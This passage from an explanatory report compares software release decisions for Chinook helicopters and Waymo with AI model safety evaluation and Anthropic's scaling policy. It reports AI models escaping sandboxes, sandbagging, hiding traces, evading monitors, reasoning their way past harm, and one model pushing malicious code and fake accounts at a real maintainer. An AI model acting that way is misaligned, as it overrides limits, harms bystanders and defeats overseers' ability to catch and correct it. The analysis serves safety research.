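To reduce the risk, the testers nevertheless recommended that crews make extra checks before flight and land as soon as possible if an engine behaved strangely. They also recommended a weight limit of 18 tonnes, which would let the helicopter land safely on one engine. Sir Donald Spiers, the official responsible for the release, made these recommendations mandatory and issued an interim release in November 1993. The measures were sensible because they did not rely on the software being correct. But both engines used the same software, so the weight limit would not have helped if one fault had stopped them together. Full release came only in September 1998, after the manufacturer had updated the software.

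On 2 June 1994, a Chinook Mk2 helicopter crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. The cause is still in dispute. The RAF's board of inquiry could not determine a definite cause but thought the crew had probably chosen too slow a climb to clear the high ground. Two senior officers then found the pilots grossly negligent. Philip and colleagues recommended setting that finding aside because RAF rules allowed such a finding only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever".

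The engineering investigator found that both engines were working normally at the time of the accident. He could not confirm that the aircraft had been fully serviceable, because fire had destroyed much of the evidence and the helicopter carried no flight recorder. The crash therefore does not show whether the software was safe, and the decision to release the Mk2 has to be judged on what officials knew in 1993.

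More evidence about that decision may still emerge. West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’* cites a High Court judgment which records that on the day of the crash the testers' base advised strongly against flying the Mk2. In 2026, the ministry was still searching its archives for documents on the aircraft's airworthiness. West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on after High Court rules challenge* reported that the court had refused the families permission to challenge the ministry's rejection of a new inquiry because they applied too late.

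The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) explains that the eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters Boeing delivered in December 2001 met the contract, but that the contract had not required anyone to analyse the cockpit software against British defence standards. The ministry had assumed it could argue that the Mk3's displays were safe because they resembled those in Dutch Chinooks. But the comparison failed because the ministry, to save money, had chosen a unique mixture of old dials and new digital displays.

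By 2004, one supplier had offered access to some of its software data. The National Audit Office warned that analysing the data would be slow and expensive and might not succeed, because the old software did not suit the methods engineers use to confirm that a design is sound. Meanwhile, the Chinook Mk3 could fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could do without the displays, so it could be used only for limited test flights.

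The ministry eventually gave up on proving the cockpit safe and had the helicopters converted to the Mk2 standard. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* put the total cost at about £422 million, compared with an original estimate of £259 million. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), the committee's chairman said that keeping the Mk3s on the ground had caused a shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan, which increased the risk to British troops.

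The ministry bought the Mk3 helicopters without the source code and documents that an assessor would need. That mistake was enough to make them unusable, even without a known fault in their software. The drone company could make the same mistake by buying its landing software from a supplier that refuses to let anyone inspect it.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, faces the testing problem every time it changes its software. Slightly more than one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so under the 3/n bound Waymo would have to drive between 200 million and 300 million miles without a death to show that a new version's death rate was no higher. Waymo instead combines many weaker kinds of evidence.

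Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that the company applies before a release.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed and how much harm would follow |
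| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver when other road users cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
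| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity events | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
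| Field safety | New dangers in service, and the ability to suspend operations |

The verification criterion is useful for any programme with open requirements. Waymo tracks a requirement as a risk if it has not passed its checks and the resulting risk is above "very low". If the risk stays above that level after mitigation, it becomes an "escalated issue", which has a deadline and needs formal review and approval.

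Each method has an owner, who proposes targets. A safety board approves the targets before each round of evaluation. The owner reports the results, and a steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The board then makes the decision.

The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce a new version gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in cities where Waymo has more experience.

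No criterion automatically outranks the others, and the board combines them by judgement. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* justifies this on the grounds that no single measure can establish a vehicle's safety. That is plausible, since a car could have a low collision rate because it keeps stopping in the road, which the impeded-progress criterion would expose. But judgement also lets a board explain away a bad result by pointing to eleven good ones. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release in the past, though no fixed rule determines when one must.

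Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Waymo, and so do the people who make the decisions. The staff who check the safety case are independent of those who wrote the methods, but they are still Waymo employees. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how demanding they were or whether a particular release met them. It warns that the twelve criteria are not sufficient without the processes behind them. The journal version, by Favaro (2026), suggests that developers could extend the criteria to cars with less automation. Both versions are good evidence of how Waymo says it makes decisions, but they do not show that the process reliably keeps unsafe software off the road.

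### A proposal for R3

The drone company's chief engineer has to bring a proposal for R3 to the release review. It could limit landings to fenced pads and add the heat-sensing monitor. The board would set the pass marks in advance:

- Nobody comes within reach of the pad in 300 observed delivery slots.
- The landing software avoids a moving dummy 300 times in a row.
- The monitor does the same in another 300 trials, with the landing software's own detection switched off.

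The company would have to repeat the affected trials after any update to the landing software or the monitor. If a trial failed, the company would have to improve the design or restrict landings further.

The first release would be capped at 10,000 landings. If the safety argument were wrong by a factor of 100, and one landing in 10,000 injured someone, the expected harm under that cap would be one injury. R3 would remain "unverified" in the matrix, and someone above the programme manager would have to accept the risk. Even if nobody were hurt, those 10,000 landings would show only that the injury rate was below about 1 in 3,300. The case for R3 would still depend mainly on the fences, the monitor and the assumption that they do not fail together.

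## What cannot yet be measured about an AI model's safety

The drone company cannot verify R3 before release, but it knows that it would have to count landings and the injuries they cause. The developer of an AI model often doesn't know what to count. Current models write text and code, and many work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. Nobody can list everything people will ask these models to do, so there is no obvious unit to count in place of landings.

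A model could be capable of helping to design a weapon, refuse every user who asks for that help, and still delete a customer's files while trying to finish a job, so developers test for each of these separately.

| Property | What testers measure | What stays open | Usual direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Success at harmful or closely related tasks | What the model could do with better instructions, better tools or more time | Ability looks too low |
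| Safeguards against misuse | How hard experts find it to get past them | Attacks that nobody tried | Safeguards look too strong |
| Conduct when the stakes are high | How often the model breaks its limits in staged scenarios | Whether it acts the same way in real use | Either way |

### Dangerous abilities

A success is much stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks. In May 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the harder of two networks, as Shah (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can do the task. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that it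 couldn't, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

A model can also fail because of how testers set up the task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it. Researchers use the term under-elicitation when testers fail to draw out an ability that a model has. AISI capped each task in its May tests at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It had allowed up to 100 million in other experiments, and it expected scores to rise with a larger budget. The cap makes models easier to compare, but the resulting scores understate what a patient attacker could achieve.

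When a model refuses a task, it can look unable to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes one remedy. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training, which was less likely to refuse.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company considered that a model might sandbag either because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or in order to improve its chances of release or reduce its monitoring.

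Test results in biology still leave much to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of scientists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model released in November 2026. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so their reports might have been better with a smoother set-up.

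Anthropic compares such results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it says it will apply stronger safeguards. It decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second biology threshold. The blogger agreed but complained that Anthropic had not explained what higher score would have changed its decision. An engineer would call that threshold partly TBD, and Anthropic could still set its value to suit the score.

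### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to anyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for approved organisations. For anyone without access to Mythos, protection from the model's dangerous abilities depends largely on those safeguards.

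Testers can roughly measure the strength of a model's safeguards by how long experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around its safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours between model generations, or about 40 times. The institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

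The average time to find a jailbreak matters less than the time until the first person finds one and shares it. A small expert team working for a few weeks cannot try everything that thousands of users will try over a year. The team may be more skilled than most of those users, which partly offsets its smaller number of attempts, but one skilled attacker is enough. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Opus 5.5, and how reassuring that is depends on how hard the testers looked.

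A model may block fewer requests because it raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more attacks, so the number of blocked requests alone doesn't show how well its safeguards work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. To find out why the number fell, testers would have to run the same attacks and the same harmless requests against both versions.

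### Conduct in staged scenarios

Tests of a model's abilities measure what it can do, but tests of its conduct have to determine whether it will actually misbehave, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains. Testers usually set up a situation where the model could misbehave and count how often it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research.

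For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could complete most of the tasks only by leaving it. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
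| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, so the newer model behaves differently in these scenarios. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800 and could easily be chance.

These figures do not measure the rate of misconduct in ordinary use. They probably overstate how often the model would cross a boundary there, because most customers do not give a model an impossible task and a weakly enforced boundary. Still, 3.1% means the model crossed the boundary in more than 50 scenarios, and a widely used model attempts millions of tasks. The figures also cover only one kind of misconduct and do not measure how much damage each case could have done.

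Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, except Fable 5.2, which is the same model and was comparable. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict. If the model left the sandbox less often because it suspected a test, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

### The July 2026 incident

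In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

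During the run, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., AISI, October 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements suggesting or confirming that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue from each version, with simulated replies to its actions so that it could harm nobody, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

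After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 statements in place, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

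Good answers in an interview are therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well during a long and difficult task. A developer who checked a requirement such as "the model does not harm bystanders" by asking the model about bystanders would have passed Mythos 5 on many of these versions.

The model's reasons were also often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it frequently treated ordinary facts, such as a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as signs of a simulation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that it arose because training had rewarded finishing the task. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, since they did not have details of Anthropic's training.

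To see how common the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through each several times.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
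| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score but support different predictions. GPT-5.5 (an OpenAI model, like the other GPTs) mostly stopped because it expected an attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack to be wrong. Even for Opus 5.5, a clean record over 100 different exercises is consistent with a rate of up to about 3% by the 3/n bound, and that bound applies only to exercises like these. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its working memory before reaching the planned end.

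### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be under evaluation. It can distort results in either direction. A model may misbehave more than it would in reality if it thinks its surroundings are fake and so expects nobody to get hurt, or behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

In AISI's October study, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. The later Claude models suspected this much more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.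 Both could have contributed, and Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that their results could not separate the two.

AISI published its findings as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026). By December, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 was considering whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The model may not have believed it was under evaluation in all of those runs, but the figure leaves testers with very few others for comparison. In 1,000 such runs, the model would not mention the possibility in about 40. If it behaved perfectly in all 40, the 3/n bound would still allow misconduct in up to 7.5% of similar runs.

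Those 40 runs would also be a poor comparison group. The model might have suspected a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that raised no suspicion might differ from the rest in other ways, for example by being shorter or less tempting.

A better experiment changes the model's awareness without changing the task. AISI came close to this by adding statements aimed at the belief that a target is simulated. The statements changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer but not what it did, which suggests that the belief was not the main cause of its attack. OpenAI instead increased awareness, and found that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

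A model may behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. To check for this, researchers could make the scenario more convincing, or suppress the internal signals that accompany the suspicion, and then rerun the test. If misconduct rose, the original score overstated the model's safety. Suppression could also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so researchers would need to suppress unrelated signals as well and check that conduct stayed the same.

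cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had measured how common awareness was. In 43% of its automated audits, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A reader of that number still cannot tell whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

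More realistic tests help in the meantime. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real internal work. The company also concedes that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation, and they showed signs of this in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic. A model that makes this mistake could do damage by dismissing real consequences as part of a test.

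### Monitoring a model at work

If tests cannot predict how a model will behave, a developer can watch it in use and intervene. The runtime monitor, which plays the same role as the heat sensor on the drone, is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning as it works. Its value depends on how much it can see. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concluded that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

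The more a model can work out without writing, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. When AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave subjects out without being told to.

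AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, which refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there.

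This is consistent with Anthropic's 3.1%, which measures how often the model went outside on its own initiative. AISI measured how well it could do so when told to. A model that scores low on the first measure and high on the second rarely tries to go outside but would be hard to catch if it did. However, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misconduct that takes long reasoning.

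Motivated reasoning weakens monitoring in another way. Anthropic found that the monitor it used to review records afterward would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's explanation made its actions sound legitimate.

### Internal inspection and records of use

A neural network's internal activity can reveal information that its words do not. Researchers have linked some patterns of activity to concepts, and a tool can roughly translate the patterns into sentences. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that gave itself a permission it should not have had and then removed the traces. The model described the removal as harmless tidying, but patterns linked to concealment were active at the time, and the tool's translation described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

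Inspection of this kind can help explain an incident and can reveal test awareness that a model never states. It is less useful for showing that a model has no hidden problem, because the translations are predictions that may be wrong, and researchers can look only for concepts they have thought of and know how to find. A clean reading, like a safeguard test in which nobody found a jailbreak, does not rule out a problem.

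Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Some of Anthropic's concerns involved long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce in a day.

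Records can also show whether a known problem is widespread. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is good evidence about this type of incident, provided that Claude recognises misconduct by Claude. It provides little evidence about misconduct that leaves no sign of internet access.

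A low rate of misconduct can still mean many cases. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported some misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response by the model), all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. At a rate just below that limit, 100 million completions would include nearly 10,000 cases, not counting any the monitor missed.

Ordinary work also gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic, so millions of uneventful records may include hardly any relevant cases. A developer can look for the closest equivalents, such as times when a model had access to passwords it did not need, and count how often it left them alone.

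## How AI developers decide to release with safety questions open

The leading AI developers use their own safety policies to decide when to release a model. Newer laws mostly require them to document how they decide. Each policy has to specify what happens when tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, a situation developers now face regularly.

### Acting as if a model had crossed a threshold

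Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would apply a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, combined filters against misuse with stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

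From October 2024, the policy also required Anthropic to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as if the model had crossed it. The burden of proof therefore fell on whoever wanted to release the model with weaker safeguards, the reverse of what happened before Challenger's launch.

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several other developers also added safeguards as a precaution that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop such weapons.

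The developers could take precautions in these cases because the safeguards existed. If Opus 4 turned out not to need them, Anthropic's filters would block some harmless questions about biology, which is much less serious than helping someone start an epidemic.

The rule still let the company decide how strict the safeguards had to be. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from a few employees. That is plausible, but an engineer would be suspicious of any requirement relaxed a week before the system had to meet it.

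### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it said that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. The drone company has the same problem with its monthly software updates.

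A threshold on AI research caused similar trouble. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required.

Anthropic's other reason was that it might be unable to build the safeguards needed for more capable models. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". A developer that must act as if a model had crossed a threshold has to stop if no adequate safeguards exist for that threshold. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

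Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. The table condenses both lists. "Misaligned" AI acts in ways its developers and users would object to if they fully understood what it was doing.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
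| Significant help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
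| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on its abilities, conduct, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automation of AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, assess the models' conduct, and publish reports with outside review | Make strong arguments covering misuse by states, malicious employees and dangerous goals in the models |

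Anthropic says it cannot commit to the right-hand column by itself, because if one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence over safety. It does promise to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its closest competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

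The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contained only soft commitments and aspirations. The blogger later argued that companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it should not count. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi nevertheless thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made good release decisions so far.

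Anthropic's argument about competitors is partly reasonable, since a pause by one company would not stop the others, and a promise that nobody can keep gives little protection. But every developer could use the same argument to justify continuing, just as a drone company could say that its rivals would fly without parachutes. Aviation regulators remove that excuse by applying the same rules to everyone, which Anthropic also recommends for AI.

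### Risk reports and the people who approve them

Version 3.0 introduced risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each one covers the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It sets out the evidence, the mitigations and the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

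Including internal models matters because a developer can take a serious risk without releasing anything. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the August report covered an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic planned to use it only inside the company. A misaligned model used internally might tamper with safety research or the training of its successors.

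Specialists at Anthropic draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers already create.

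NASA's technical authorities must agree to a decision about residual risk, but Anthropic's policy gives no separate group of safety specialists an equivalent veto. The policy relies more on openness within the company. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

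METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that report anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work relatively lightweight because they had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But under such terms readers depend on the company's restraint, and they might never learn of a review it blocked. In a full review under the policy, the reviewers could have published anything except confidential information.

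The reports have still revealed things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access route, disclosed in the August report, that stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. thezvi had doubted that the reports would be useful, but changed position after reading the August report.

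### How Anthropic rated one risk "low"

The August report's treatment of misalignment shows how a developer turns incomplete evidence into a rating. Anthropic first listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include sabotaging safety research, hiding malicious code for a later model to use, and copying itself to outside computers. It then divided the possible misalignment into three kinds:

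- misalignment that it already has reason to believe exists;
- unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations;
- unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular situations.

For each kind, the expected harm is the product of three quantities:

Expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause if nobody intervened × share of that harm that the mitigations would fail to prevent

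Anthropic supported its estimates with a chain of claims, which the table condenses.

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to evade oversight | Probably not strong | In tests, models are poor at reasoning or acting without leaving signs | A model that could hide this ability might do so in the tests |
| Known misalignment | Low expected harm | Models misbehaved to finish tasks, without catastrophic results | Known incidents may not include the worst conduct |
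| Unknown misalignment in many situations | Very unlikely | Training and testing would probably have revealed it | Models may recognise the tests |
| Unknown misalignment in particular situations | Low expected harm, with less confidence | Current models would struggle to carry out a catastrophic plan | The triggering situation may never occur in a test |
| Mitigations | Likely to prevent a catastrophe, but only "somewhat likely" if the unknown misalignment is widespread | A model would need many attempts, and monitors would catch at least one | One attempt may be enough |
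| The list of eight dangers | Sufficient | Anthropic looked for other routes to catastrophe | Nobody may have thought of the one that matters |

The argument about repeated attempts depends on how many attempts the model needs and whether they are independent. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. It then has a 96% chance of catching at least one in 30, but only a 10% chance if the model needs a single attempt. If the model acts only when it correctly believes that nobody is watching, the attempts are not independent, and all 30 might go unnoticed.

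Many of the claims also rely on the first one, so most of the safety case depends on a single unverified requirement. Anthropic has mostly seen no sign of severe misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a misaligned model could not conceal the signs. thezvi noted that the company acknowledged this dependence.

The formula needs numbers, but Anthropic's claims use words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Suppose unknown misalignment in many situations would certainly cause a catastrophe unless the mitigations worked, and they work 60% of the time. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of such misalignment, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.01 × 0.4, or 1 in 250. If it means one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 25,000. Both readings fit the words, but most people would find a 1 in 250 chance unacceptable.

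In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its rating of this risk in a summary for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. Two months later, the company raised the rating to "low". The Next Web reported that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but was less certain because several models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The company had not yet reviewed the records of the most serious case, Mythos 5's attack on a real software project in July.

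Raising a rating because of doubt is sensible and follows the spirit of the old rule. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to do anything differently when a risk moves from "very low" to "low". The same two people normally make the decision in either case, whereas in the US military it would pass to someone more senior.

thezvi agreed with "low" but not with much of the reasoning, and doubted that the company would notice serious misconduct. It had discovered that its models had broken into real websites during tests only when it searched old records, after problems at OpenAI had prompted it to look.

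For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic listed what had changed since August instead of writing a new argument, as thezvi explained. The new model was better at evading oversight, which also weakened the evidence from tests of its conduct. Anthropic considered the other claims unaffected and said its conclusions had more support than they needed, so it kept the rating at "low".

Describing only the changes saves work and helps readers find what is new. But thezvi warned that a developer could then keep using an argument that was no longer credible, since each change might look too small to matter. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in much the same way. Anthropic could guard against this by stating in advance how well a model would have to evade oversight for the August argument to stop applying.

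### The AI research threshold in November 2026

In the same release, much depended on the rule for handling doubt. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably caused by automated research and likely to accelerate further.

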